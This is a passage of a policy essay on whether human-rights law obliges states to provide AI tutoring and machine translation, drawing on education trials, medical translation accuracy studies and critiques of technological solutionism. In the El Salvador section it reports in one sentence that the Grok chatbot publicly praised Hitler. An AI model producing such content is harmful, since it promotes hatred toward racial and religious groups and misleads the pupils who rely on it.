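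Giving AI to teachers does not always help. Teachers in Türkiye who received a general chatbot for a semester used it mostly to produce teaching materials, which they hardly revised. Their students became less motivated. Exam scores did not change on average but fell among students of weaker teachers. Tutor CoPilot gave a tutor one suggestion at a time while a child waited for an answer, whereas the chatbot in Türkiye could produce a whole worksheet that a teacher could use without checking.

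Of all these uses, Tutor CoPilot fits article 13 best because, under the general comment, states should train teachers and pay them properly. It may also suit places where teachers have had little training. But it cannot help a class that has no tutor or teacher.

### What governments have chosen

Governments have drawn very different conclusions from this evidence. In September 2025, Estonia started giving about 20,000 upper secondary students access to AI, along with training for their teachers. According to EdSurge's *AI Won't Replace Educators But It Is Changing How Students Learn*, it has kept AI out of earlier grades so that younger children first build basic knowledge and skills. This policy is easy to defend under article 13, since upper secondary students can already read well and the state has not taken away anyone's teacher.

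El Salvador moved faster, announcing in December 2025 that more than a million pupils at over 5,000 public schools would get Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, within two years. Five months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. Article 13 requires education to promote understanding among racial and religious groups, so the government would need good evidence that the school version was safe, as well as evidence that children learn from it. The government could fairly answer that many of its pupils have never had individual help of any kind, but that would justify a trial in fifty schools much better than a contract for every school.

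South Korea's AI textbooks show what can go wrong with a hurried national programme. The country introduced them for maths, English and computing in March 2025, after spending about 1.2 trillion won. Teachers and parents complained of errors, extra work and too much screen time. In August the National Assembly reclassified the books as supplementary material, making them optional, and within months about half of the roughly 4,000 schools using them had stopped. The reclassification was hardly a retrogressive measure, because nobody had shown that children learned more from the new textbooks than from paper ones.

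The British government announced in January 2026 that about 450,000 poorer pupils who receive free school meals would get AI tutoring, with trials in the autumn and finished tools by the end of 2027, according to 何 (2026), in *英國擬推 AI 輔導弱勢學童 專家樂觀中帶憂慮*, a Taiwanese news report. In June it chose six companies to develop the tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). Human tutors asked to be consulted and worried about a lack of human oversight, according to Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*.

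Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat member of parliament, fears that rich children will have human tutors and poor children only chatbots. Under the general comment, states may take special measures for disadvantaged groups, provided that these are temporary and do not keep separate or unequal standards in place. The government says the software will not replace teachers. But England subsidised human tutoring for disadvantaged pupils from 2020 and ended the scheme in 2024. Some children could have lost a tutor then and receive software three years later, and they could reasonably ask whether software was the better use of the money.

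The government also has to choose among products whose makers promise a lot. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a pilot backed by the education department found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate".

### New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts stopped most student use of generative AI. New York City's moratorium lasts one school year and covers nearly 600,000 children, from two-year-olds to eighth-graders (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It makes exceptions for students with disabilities who use assistive technology and for English learners. Up to 50,000 high school students will try five AI programs under a teacher's supervision, and a panel will study the results and recommend what to do next.

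Los Angeles went further and blocked AI on school devices for students of all ages. Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* puts the number of students at about 378,000. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after taking a course in responsible use, according to K-12 Dive. The district says it is reviewing safeguards.

The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so article 13 binds neither city. If it did, New York would have a good defence, because its measure is short, has exceptions where AI may be hard to replace, and comes with a plan to gather evidence. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that he had seen no study showing a benefit for younger pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education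 Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). The trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues supports him, since it covered three of the same grades and found no overall benefit. But he overstated the case a little. Tutor CoPilot helped school-age children, though only their tutors used it, and two studies without random assignment found higher state test scores among sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading program.

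Los Angeles would have more to explain, because its ban includes older teenagers, who can judge an AI's answers better than a seven-year-old can. Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the ban also surprised parents and the school board. But a one-year pause during a review is a modest step, and the district can still adopt New York's position.

Both bans may fail to keep students from using AI. Klein (2026) writes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that software companies are building AI into so many products that it is very difficult to block it all. Students can also still use AI at home if their families have a computer and an internet connection. If AI helps children learn, the bans will widen the gap between rich and poor pupils, but if children mostly use it to avoid their homework, those without it may be better off.

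Estonia's programme and New York's moratorium are both consistent with the right to education. Article 13 gives states wide discretion over methods, and the evidence on AI tutoring for teenagers with trained teachers differs from the evidence for small children. It would be much harder to defend a permanent ban that ignored good new trials, or a national contract that nobody evaluated.

### When would AI tutoring become a duty?

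Schools have nothing like WHO's approval of tuberculosis software to guide them. Before a state had to provide AI tutoring, it would need trials showing that children who had used the tutor still did better at least a school year later, when working without it. The trials would have to take place in ordinary schools, and someone other than the developer would have to run them.

New trials in England will supply part of this evidence. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes three experiments planned for 2027 at up to 134 schools, covering maths homework, science revision and biology lessons, with a particular focus on disadvantaged pupils. In the biology trial, pupils will take a test about three weeks after their lessons, a longer gap than in most earlier studies but still far less than a year.

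A company may replace its model before a long trial ends, so *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes quick randomized trials that schools could repeat as a product changes. It applies the method to Medly, a tutoring program for science exams. The quick trials could follow one long trial that established whether the type of tutoring works.

Good average results would not be enough, either. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between pupils. The results from Nigeria and Sierra Leone suggest that it may widen the gap, although in a Taiwanese trial with 770 high school students, software that adjusted the order of programming exercises helped beginners most. If a state's duty is to children who cannot read, those children would have to benefit. A programme that helped only the strongest pupils might still be worth having,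 but it would not fulfil the duty that justified it.

The state would also have to compare AI with other ways of spending the money. In 2023 an international panel of education researchers rated two low-tech methods among the best value for poorer countries. One gives teachers detailed lesson plans and training, and the other groups children by what they can already do. Suppose AI tutoring and lesson plans each raise scores by 0.10 standard deviations, but AI tutoring costs $20 per child and lesson plans cost $10. The state should pay for the lesson plans first. AI tutoring would come next if it raised scores further in classes that already had the plans.

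Until a state has such evidence, article 13 permits AI tutoring without requiring it. But where most ten-year-olds cannot read, the government already has a duty to act, and it should be able to explain which methods it considered and why it chose the ones it did. A small trial of AI tutoring would be a reasonable part of its response, particularly in schools that already have computers and a supervising adult. If the gains in Sierra Leone lasted a year, reached the weaker pupils and were repeated in an independent trial, a ministry with such schools would need a good reason not to extend the programme to them. Where schools have no electricity, the ministry's duty to provide teachers and lesson plans would come long before any duty to provide a chatbot.

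## Does cheap machine translation create a duty to serve people in their own language?

A correct X-ray result or a good reading lesson is of little use to someone who does not understand the language it is in. Interpreters and translators are expensive, and most public services provide them for only a few common languages. Machine translation now costs almost nothing per page. Whether this changes what a state owes depends on whether cost ever limited its duty to serve people in their own language.

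### The interpreter in a criminal trial

Article 14(3)(f) of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a free interpreter if they cannot understand or speak the language of the court. The article has no clause about available resources, so a poor state owes the interpreter as fully as a rich one does. The Human Rights Committee monitors the treaty, and its *General Comment No. 32* (2007), the standard reading of article 14, treats equality before the courts as a way of protecting the rule of law.

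Cheaper translation therefore mainly changes how a state meets its duty to translate for people accused of crimes. In a case recorded in Atlas of Torture, an online database, a prisoner's indictment existed only in Kyrgyz, a language that, according to his brother, the prisoner could not understand. The Human Rights Committee held that the state must make "all necessary efforts" to give an accused person a free translation, and found a violation. Today a machine could draft a translation of such an indictment in minutes, and a translator could check it the same day. The state would have less excuse for delay, but its duty would be the same.

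Free translation also would not help the case of someone who already understands the court. *Right to an Interpreter*, a collection of the Human Rights Committee's decisions, includes a complaint by a Breton speaker in France who also knew French. He lost for reasons unrelated to cost. France provides interpreters for people who cannot follow French, but gives nobody a general right to speak their own language in court.

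Price may matter, though, for documents that the right to translation does not clearly cover. In *Harward v Norway* (1994), the Human Rights Committee held that an accused person is not entitled to a translation of every relevant document if their lawyer has access to the file. European Union Directive 2010/64/EU similarly requires written translations only of essential documents, including the charge and the judgment, and leaves the authorities to decide which others are essential. These translations must be good enough to keep the trial fair, and an unchecked machine translation of the charge would probably not be. But if a rough translation of the other thousand pages costs a few dollars, a court would struggle to explain why the accused should not have one.

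### Clinics, schools and benefit offices

Outside the criminal courts, cost has limited the duty from the start. In its General Comment No. 20 (2009), on discrimination, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote that information about public services should be available "as far as possible" in the languages that minorities speak, and machine translation makes more possible. The Committee also accepted lack of money as a justification for unequal treatment only if the state has made every effort to remove the inequality as a matter of priority. A benefit office that prints its forms in one language because translators are expensive has a weaker excuse once a translator only has to correct a machine's draft.

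Some governments restrict other languages for reasons unrelated to cost. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed English-only teaching in Head Start, the federally funded preschool programme, which has long supported bilingual children (Mader, 2026, *English-only proposal for Head Start would set kids back*). Cheaper translation does not address a government's objection to the other language itself. Parents would have to challenge the policy as discrimination or as bad education.

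### How accurate is it in real use?

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent test of written translation. It used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, split into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the sections into four languages, and other translators scored the results without knowing which were which. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient. In one translation, an instruction to check that the feeding tube was in the right place referred to a "test tube" instead. In another, a warning that surgery might cause changes in sensation became a warning about "changes in poetry".

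Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, compared the app's translation of speech with that of trained interpreters in six languages. They used 14 passages from recorded clinic visits, including the hesitations. Other translators translated the results back into English, and a clinician judged whether any errors were clinically significant. The table gives the share of passages with such errors in each study.

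| Language | Written: AI | Written: professional | Spoken: app | Spoken: interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 14% | 0% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | – | – |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | – | – |
| Arabic | – | – | 36% | 0% |
| Amharic | – | – | 29% | 21% |
| Swahili | – | – | 50% | 0% |
| Burmese | – | – | 57% | 0% |

With only 14 spoken passages per language, a single mistake moves a figure by seven points. For Burmese, Feinberg and colleagues also list eight clinically wrong passages but only four linguistically wrong ones, which is puzzling because the clinician was supposed to review only passages with linguistic errors. The overall difference, 33 per cent for the app against 5 per cent for professional interpreters, is probably too large to result from such problems alone. Still, about a third of the interpreters' Somali instruction sets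 contained at least one clinically impactful error.

Translation systems learn largely from existing text, and there is far less of it in Somali than in Spanish. The Seattle team also tried to improve the software by training it on the hospital's own translated leaflets. They had 1,917 in Spanish and 216 in Chinese, but the vendor did not offer this option for Somali. Languages with a very different structure from English are also harder to translate, which may be why the Chinese translations were poor even though Chinese has hundreds of millions of readers.

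The Seattle hospital chose a conventional translation system because its staff worried that a large language model might invent content. Since then, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of discharge instructions, and Spanish-speaking doctors and interpreters judged the results accurate. The evidence for smaller languages is thinner. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese translations, whereas Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot both made some. However, they tested only four short texts, using the tools of September 2024. Today's models are surely better, but a hospital cannot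 assume without testing them that they translate into Somali as well as they do into Spanish.

High accuracy per sentence can also mislead. The review *Beyond translation* cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90 per cent of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. Suppose the true figure is 95 per cent and a patient's instructions have 15 sentences. If mistakes fall independently, the chance of at least one is

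1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54 per cent

Even if each sentence has a 99 per cent chance of being translated correctly, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the document is still 14 per cent. Many such mistakes would be harmless, but the patient has no way to tell which ones are, and smooth writing makes them harder to notice. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites an evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations that found potentially harmful errors in text that generally scored well for readability.

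In conversation, people can at least ask again if something is unclear. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, compared their university's own speech app with certified interpreters in scripted Spanish consultations. On a five-point scale, the app scored close to the interpreters on meaning (4.70 against 4.82) but well below them on fluency (3.72 against 4.86). Real patients mumble, interrupt and have accents, so a scripted test probably overstates how well the app would perform with them.

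Emerson (2026) is more optimistic in the *Irish Times* column *Lost in translation*, arguing that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. That would follow if the setting were the main difficulty, but on these figures the language matters more. A tool that translates Spanish adequately in an emergency department could still fail a Somali speaker at a library desk.

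### What the rules allow

American hospitals have unusually detailed rules on language help. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applies it to patients with limited English. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires language help to be free, accurate and timely, and requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter where a patient needs one. Hospitals may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it if the text is critical to the patient's rights or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of those conditions.

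The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defended the review requirement on the grounds that every study had found error rates too high for use in health care, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. That description clearly fits the Somali results but no longer fits the newer Spanish ones. A rule that varied with the evidence for each language would be more accurate but harder for a busy ward to follow.

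The legal position is less clear for speech. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework does not clearly cover or exclude AI. A qualified interpreter must follow accepted ethical principles, such as confidentiality, and it is hard to see how an app could do that by itself. In an emergency, the rule lets a hospital rely on an accompanying adult until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or adds to what was said. It has no similar exception for apps, though an app may sometimes interpret better than a frightened relative.

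For other federal services, an executive order of 2000 had told agencies to make their programmes accessible to people with limited English. Guidance under the order asked organisations with federal funding to weigh how many such people they served, how often, how important the service was, and what help would cost relative to their resources. As under disability law, a cheaper tool could therefore have enlarged the duty. President Trump weakened the duty on 1 March 2025, when he made English the official language, revoked the order and instructed the attorney general to withdraw the guidance. Agencies could still offer services in other languages, but in July 2025 the Justice Department advised them to cut those that were not essential, and suggested AI translation as a cheap option where they still needed to communicate.

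As NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) argues, the withdrawal did not repeal civil rights law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still bans discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes. Federal regulations had long extended this ban to policies that exclude people unintentionally, as most English-only services do. The Justice Department dropped this extension in December 2025, writing in the Federal Register (2025) that it was in considerable tension with the statute and the constitution. NHeLP, an American health-law organisation, objected that people with limited English would lose a way to challenge seemingly neutral barriers. In July 2026 HHS (2026) made the same change to its own Title VI regulations, and so did the Education Department, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds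 disparate impact rule* (2026).

The hospital rule is separate from these regulations, and its requirements on interpreters and human review were still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that a court had struck down other parts of the 2024 rule, which dealt with sex discrimination and gender identity. An American patient who speaks little English therefore has a much more definite claim than a parent at a school or an applicant at a benefit office.

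England has been more cautious about the technology. NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting in primary care advised against automated online services such as Google Translate because nobody could guarantee their quality. That made sense as a warning to doctors who might otherwise skip the interpreter. But if a practice avoids machine translation altogether, a patient who needs a translation may go home with a leaflet in English.

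### A hospital with forty languages

Suppose a hospital's patients speak 40 languages besides English, and it employs interpreters for five. Many hospitals are in a similar position. University of Utah Health's *Find an Interpreter* (2022), for example, lists Spanish interpreters on staff and other resources for most spoken languages.

Patients with limited English make 10,000 visits a year to the imaginary hospital. The five staffed languages cover 8,000 of these visits, and a telephone interpreting service covers another 1,800, in 25 languages. The hospital cannot find an interpreter on the day for the remaining 200 visits, which involve ten languages. For conversation, a translation app would therefore provide help where there was none in only 2 per cent of visits, and it is likely to work worst in those ten languages.

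Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 per cent of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in their preferred language. At that rate, the patient would leave with instructions in English after 9,200 of the hospital's 10,000 visits. Professional translation commonly takes several days, as Martos and colleagues note, and by then the patient may have taken the wrong dose.

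The hospital has $50,000 a year to spend on this. A typical set of instructions in Seattle ran to 243 words. If a translator charges 20 cents a word to start from scratch and 8 cents to correct a machine draft, each set costs about $49 from scratch or $19 with a machine draft. The budget then covers roughly 1,000 patients without the machine and 2,600 with it. That is a large improvement, but about 6,600 visits still go without a translation, because cheaper software does not lower the price of the human check.

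Some of that gap can be closed without AI. In Seattle, 27 of the 34 sets consisted entirely of standard templates. A hospital could have each template translated once into every language for which it can find a translator, then reuse the translations for years. Machine translation would then be needed only for what the doctor wrote for each patient, and translators could spend their time on doses, warning signs and the languages in which the software makes the most mistakes.

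Hospitals tend to provide the most help in the most common languages, and new products follow the same pattern. Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45 per cent of patients speak a language other than English at home, is trying out a live translation tool that will start with ten common languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). It makes sense to start with the languages in which the tool works. But if it saves staff time in those languages, patients who speak rarer ones have a strong claim to that time.

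As with X-ray software, the hospital should compare the machine with what each group of patients would otherwise get.

| Use | What patients have now | Effect of the machine | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders in 40 languages | English only | Adds access | Provide them, with a number to call about mistakes |
| Discharge instructions | Mostly English only | Adds access, if a translator checks the text | Provide as many as it can check, riskiest first |
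| Conversation in one of the ten rarest languages | Gestures or a relative | Adds some access | Use the app for simple questions and keep looking for an interpreter |
| Explaining an operation to a Spanish speaker | A staff interpreter | Replaces a better service | Keep the interpreter |

In the first two rows, a low price removes most of the excuse for doing nothing. A wrong appointment time is annoying but easy to correct, so nobody needs to check every reminder. The third row is harder. If half of what the app produces in a rare language could be clinically wrong, a nurse might use it to ask where the pain is, since the patient can point, but should not use it to explain insulin. The nurse can also ask patients to repeat the plan in their own words. The app may garble the repetition too, but an odd answer at least shows that something has gone wrong. Without such a check, staff may not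 notice the problem. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live machine interpreting in which health workers thought they had achieved their aim in over 80 per cent of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54 per cent.

The last row does not support a new duty, because the patient already has a good service and the lower price only gives the hospital a reason to want a different one. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites earlier research showing that interpreters also clarify medical information and mediate between cultures, and it concludes that AI tools should not replace them. A hospital that dismissed its interpreters to save money would have to justify a retrogressive measure. It could more easily defend moving Spanish appointment calls to the app so that its interpreters had more time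 for consultations.

### Automated signing

Deaf people who use sign language have heard similar promises about avatars, animated figures that sign. In 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters warned against using avatars in place of human interpreters. They said avatars might be suitable for fixed information prepared in advance, such as standard announcements at a railway station.

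Their caution has good linguistic grounds. A sign language has its own grammar, distinct from that of any spoken language, and signers use the face, the body and the space around them to mark questions, negation and who did what to whom. An avatar that signs with its hands but keeps its face still can turn a question into a statement. There are also hundreds of sign languages, and most have few recordings for training a system. Because an avatar only produces signs, a doctor who depends on a patient's signed answers needs a second system to understand them. The UN's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006) lists "professional sign language interpreters" among the kinds of live help that states should provide.

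Defenders of automation can reply that technology has already greatly widened access. Text messages let deaf people make arrangements without asking a hearing relative to phone for them, and automatic captions opened up meetings and videos that nobody would have paid a person to caption. US health regulations in the eCFR list captioning and written materials alongside qualified interpreters as aids for disabled patients. Most people with hearing loss do not sign, and good captions may be better than any interpreter for someone who went deaf at 60.

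But written English is often a second language for people who grew up signing, so captions can leave them in much the same position as a Somali speaker with an English leaflet. Captions and texts also succeeded mostly where there had been no interpreter. By that standard, a railway could owe signed announcements once avatars are cheap and deaf signers have confirmed that they understand them, but a surgeon explaining an operation to a deaf patient who signs would still need an interpreter.

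## Is a duty to deploy AI a form of technological solutionism?

AI may help a tuberculosis patient, a struggling reader or a Somali speaker, but they also need things software cannot supply, such as drugs, a teacher or an interpreter. Some critics therefore think that arguments for a duty to provide AI are guilty of technological solutionism, the tendency to treat social problems as technical ones and to favour technical remedies. On this view, the health ministry with no radiologist went wrong as soon as it started comparing software, because the district's real problem is poverty and decades of neglect.

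### From the technological fix to solutionism

The debate began with a defence of technical remedies by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). Weinberg complained that persuading or forcing large numbers of people to behave differently is slow and often fails. He proposed looking for technological fixes, which either remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or make it easier to solve. For example, safer cars would probably reduce road deaths sooner than a campaign to make everyone drive carefully. He also thought that cheap computers could improve elementary teaching "without having first to improve our elementary teachers", an argument similar to one some people now make for AI tutoring.

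Weinberg's favourite example was the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a woman has to accept only once, whereas she must remember a pill every day. He cited its early success in India. The device worked, but within a few years the Indian programme was in trouble because many women suffered bleeding or pain and clinics offered them little follow-up care.

He acknowledged that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, so technology would never replace social engineering. But it could give reformers more options and "buy time".

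By 2013 "fix" had become an insult, and the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised a harsher one, "solutionism", in his attack on Silicon Valley, *To Save Everything, Click Here* (excerpted in Policy Options). Weinberg's critics had mostly said that quick fixes do not suit complicated problems. Morozov added that solutionists often misunderstand the problem, or see one where none exists. He argued that they treat inefficiency and ambiguity as faults to remove, although both can be useful in politics and everyday life. He accepted that many of the problems were urgent and said he was not advocating inaction.

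Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, object that people now use "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" to condemn proposals before examining them, and they offer neutral definitions. A techno-fix is a technological remedy that requires little political power or economic pressure and no change in social norms. Techno-solutionism is the more ambitious confidence that science and engineering can transform society, including its norms. By these definitions, X-ray software in the district is a techno-fix, while a plan to replace village schools with AI tutors would be techno-solutionism.

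The definitions help separate modest proposals from radical ones, but they leave out Morozov's main point. A small app that changes nobody's habits can still rest on a misunderstanding of what people need. Sætra and Selinger are right, though, that a critic has to say what is wrong with a particular proposal, and critics make several different objections.

### What critics object to

Sometimes a technology solves a problem other than the one people have. Morozov's example was online university courses in which students graded each other's work and never met a teacher. He argued that such courses can convey facts, but a university is supposed to teach people to think critically. He cited research at Williams College which found that personal contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success better than grades did. That finding is only a correlation, and keener students may be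 more likely to seek out their professors.

The ministry has described the problem correctly for a patient who has had an X-ray and is waiting a month for the report. But suppose that half the people with tuberculosis never reach the clinic because the bus costs a day's wages. The software would improve the service only for people who already reach the clinic, and the ministry should have dealt with the bus fare first.

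Critics also object that a technical remedy leaves the causes in place. *Artificial Intelligence, Digital Technologies, and Health* (2025), a chapter by the People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, warns of a "technologic euphoria" that tries to solve every problem of a health system in the name of efficiency while ignoring structural ones. Tuberculosis, for example, spreads in crowded rooms and is more likely to kill malnourished people. In England and Wales, deaths from it had been falling for about a century before the first effective drug arrived in the 1940s. Historians still dispute how much of the fall was due to better food, better housing or the isolation of patients.

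The role of poor housing in tuberculosis is a good reason to build better houses, but a weak reason to leave X-rays unread. Sætra and Selinger compare a techno-fix to a sticking plaster, and point out that someone who treats a symptom can still understand its cause and care about it. Treating tuberculosis also removes one of its causes, since cured patients stop infecting others.

The objection is stronger if a quick fix makes deeper reform less likely. Morozov argued that quick and cheap remedies can undermine support for more demanding reforms, especially where administrators are watching costs. Some experimental evidence from outside health and education supports this. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a scheme that signed households up to green electricity by default. The effect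 disappeared when the researchers told people how little the scheme would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. A ministry could apply this lesson by publishing what its software cannot do and how many radiologists it still intends to train.

Providing a service can also increase pressure on a government to act. In the South African township of Khayelitsha, a working HIV programme strengthened the case for a national plan. Software that found several hundred untreated patients might likewise make it harder for a government to ignore them.

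Finally, buying a technology can give its supplier power over a public service. The People's Health Movement notes that a few large providers control the most widely used AI models and depend on even fewer makers of specialised chips. By August 2024, Morozov thought that "techno-solutionism" no longer described the problem. According to Conffab's *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?* (2024), he was more concerned that the public could not imagine essential information services outside Silicon Valley.

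Dependence on a supplier is a danger even if its software works perfectly. Suppose the software costs $1 per image and the ministry's radiologists can do the same work for $6. The supplier cannot raise its price much above $6, because the ministry would go back to its radiologists. Once they have retired and nobody has trained successors, the supplier can charge as much as the ministry will pay. A competing product would restore some of the ministry's bargaining power. So would a model the ministry could download and run itself, if it employed people who knew how.

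### When does a technical fix work?

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, two American scholars of science policy, proposed a way to tell promising fixes from unpromising ones in a 2008 article in *Nature*. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their three rules:

1. The technology itself must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
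2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research must build on a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine produces immunity inside the child's body, so it works even where the health service is badly run. It is also fairly easy to find out whether vaccinated children catch the disease. Researchers have been improving the same basic technology for more than two centuries, which has helped them answer many objections about safety and effectiveness.

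No technology teaches children to read as reliably as a vaccine prevents disease. Research can show how children learn, but putting the findings into practice depends on teachers' training, their incentives and the organisation of schools. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote that no teaching method had achieved lasting dominance. Since then, the evidence for phonics (teaching the links between letters and sounds) has persuaded many governments, but they still depend on teachers to apply it. Mississippi's fourth-graders rose from 49th among American states in reading in 2013 to 9th in 2024. The state had retrained its teachers, sent coaches into schools and made many children who could not read repeat third grade. None of these measures involved a new device, though holding weak readers back probably raised the fourth-grade scores somewhat.

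The table applies the three rules to AI services.

| Service | Does the tool contain the skill that is missing? | Is success easy to judge? | Is there a proven core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading X-rays for tuberculosis | Yes, for reading the image | Yes, a laboratory can check suspected cases | Yes |
| Tutoring children who cannot read | Partly, because much depends on the child and the teacher | Partly, because lasting gains take years to measure | Not yet |
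| Translating written instructions | Yes in Spanish, much less in Somali | Yes for a translator, but not for the patient | Yes, in languages with plenty of text |
| Interpreting a consultation | Partly, because people mumble and misunderstand each other | Often not, because both sides may wrongly think they have understood | Only in some languages |

X-ray software comes closest to a vaccine, but a vaccine protects the child, whereas the software only identifies which patients a nurse should test. The software passes the first rule if the ministry defines the problem as a pile of unread X-rays, but fails if the ministry defines it more broadly as deaths from tuberculosis. Applying the rules therefore still requires asking Morozov's question about what the problem is.

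The three rules help to decide what kind of duty a state could have. If a tool meets all three, a government can reasonably set targets and buy it for everyone who needs it. If a technology does not meet them, Sarewitz said, policymakers should describe research on it as exploration, with a significant chance of failure. For tutoring, that supports a duty to run trials before any duty to equip every school. For Somali translation, the rules suggest paying people to produce the missing translations, because researchers already have a method that works when there is enough text.

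### A laptop for every child

Peru tried a large-scale technical fix for its rural schools by joining One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave cheap, durable laptops to pupils in about 40 countries. The programme's founder, Nicholas Negroponte, argued that children in developing countries needed the newest technology. The laptops in Peru came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications.

In *Technology and child development*, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues compared randomly chosen schools with and without the programme. After 15 months, the number of computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used them much more both at school and at home. But the researchers found no effect on test scores in maths or language. An earlier version of the study, *Technology and Child Development* (2012), reported some gains in general cognitive skills.

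*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a possible defence of the programme, that teachers needed longer to learn how to use the machines, by following 531 rural primary schools for ten years. Of these, 296 joined the programme in 2009 and 235 served as a comparison group (VoxDev, *One Laptop per Child*, 2025). Annual exams for second-graders showed no improvement. The results rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in maths or 0.03 in reading, whereas human tutoring typically produces about 0.3. The early cognitive gains did not reappear, and pupils with laptops were no more likely to finish school or go to university. The share who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point.

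The comparison was imperfect because the government began giving laptops to the other schools in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had 0.4 per pupil. But the results were the same for older pupils, who had gone through school when the difference in laptops was larger.

Surveys of 140 of the schools suggest why so little changed. The programme included a 40-hour course for teachers, yet teachers in the laptop schools had no better digital skills than teachers in other schools, and classroom use rose only slightly. Only about a fifth of pupils took their laptops home. The children became better at using that model of laptop, but no better at using the internet. A later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the main difficulty is often effective use, since access keeps expanding.

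A government that reported only the number of computers per pupil would have claimed nearly complete success. The duty of progressive realization concerns what children learn, so Peru had a reason to stop buying laptops for this purpose once the first results were available.

AI tutoring could still do better than laptops full of e-books, which a teacher has to turn into lessons, because an AI tutor can identify a child's mistake and explain it. But the child has to use the tutor, and a teacher with 40 pupils has to find time for it in the school day.

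### Does technology only amplify what is there?

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studied technology projects in poor countries, has a general explanation for such failures. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argues that information technology multiplies what people and institutions are already able and willing to do, but cannot make up for missing ability or bad intentions.

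Suppose a good school produces 10 units of learning a year and a badly run one produces 2. A technology that added 3 units in each would more than double what children in the badly run school learned. If it multiplied learning by 1.5 instead, the good school would gain 5 units and the badly run one only 1, and the gap between them would grow from 8 to 12.

Toyama argues that richer people usually gain more because they have better access to technology, greater ability to use it, and different motives for doing so. Equal access addresses only the first of these differences. He asks readers to imagine a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village, each with a computer and 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of education, confidence and wealthy acquaintances. Toyama also cites Mark Warschauer's studies of schools,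 which found that computers helped well-run schools but either did not help struggling ones or made them worse.

Toyama has since applied this "Law of Amplification" to AI (University of Michigan School of Information, *Toyama*, 2023). Some evidence on AI supports him, such as the tutoring trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones. But Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what a human tutor might say next, helped the weakest tutors most, and X-ray software can read images in a clinic where nobody else can.

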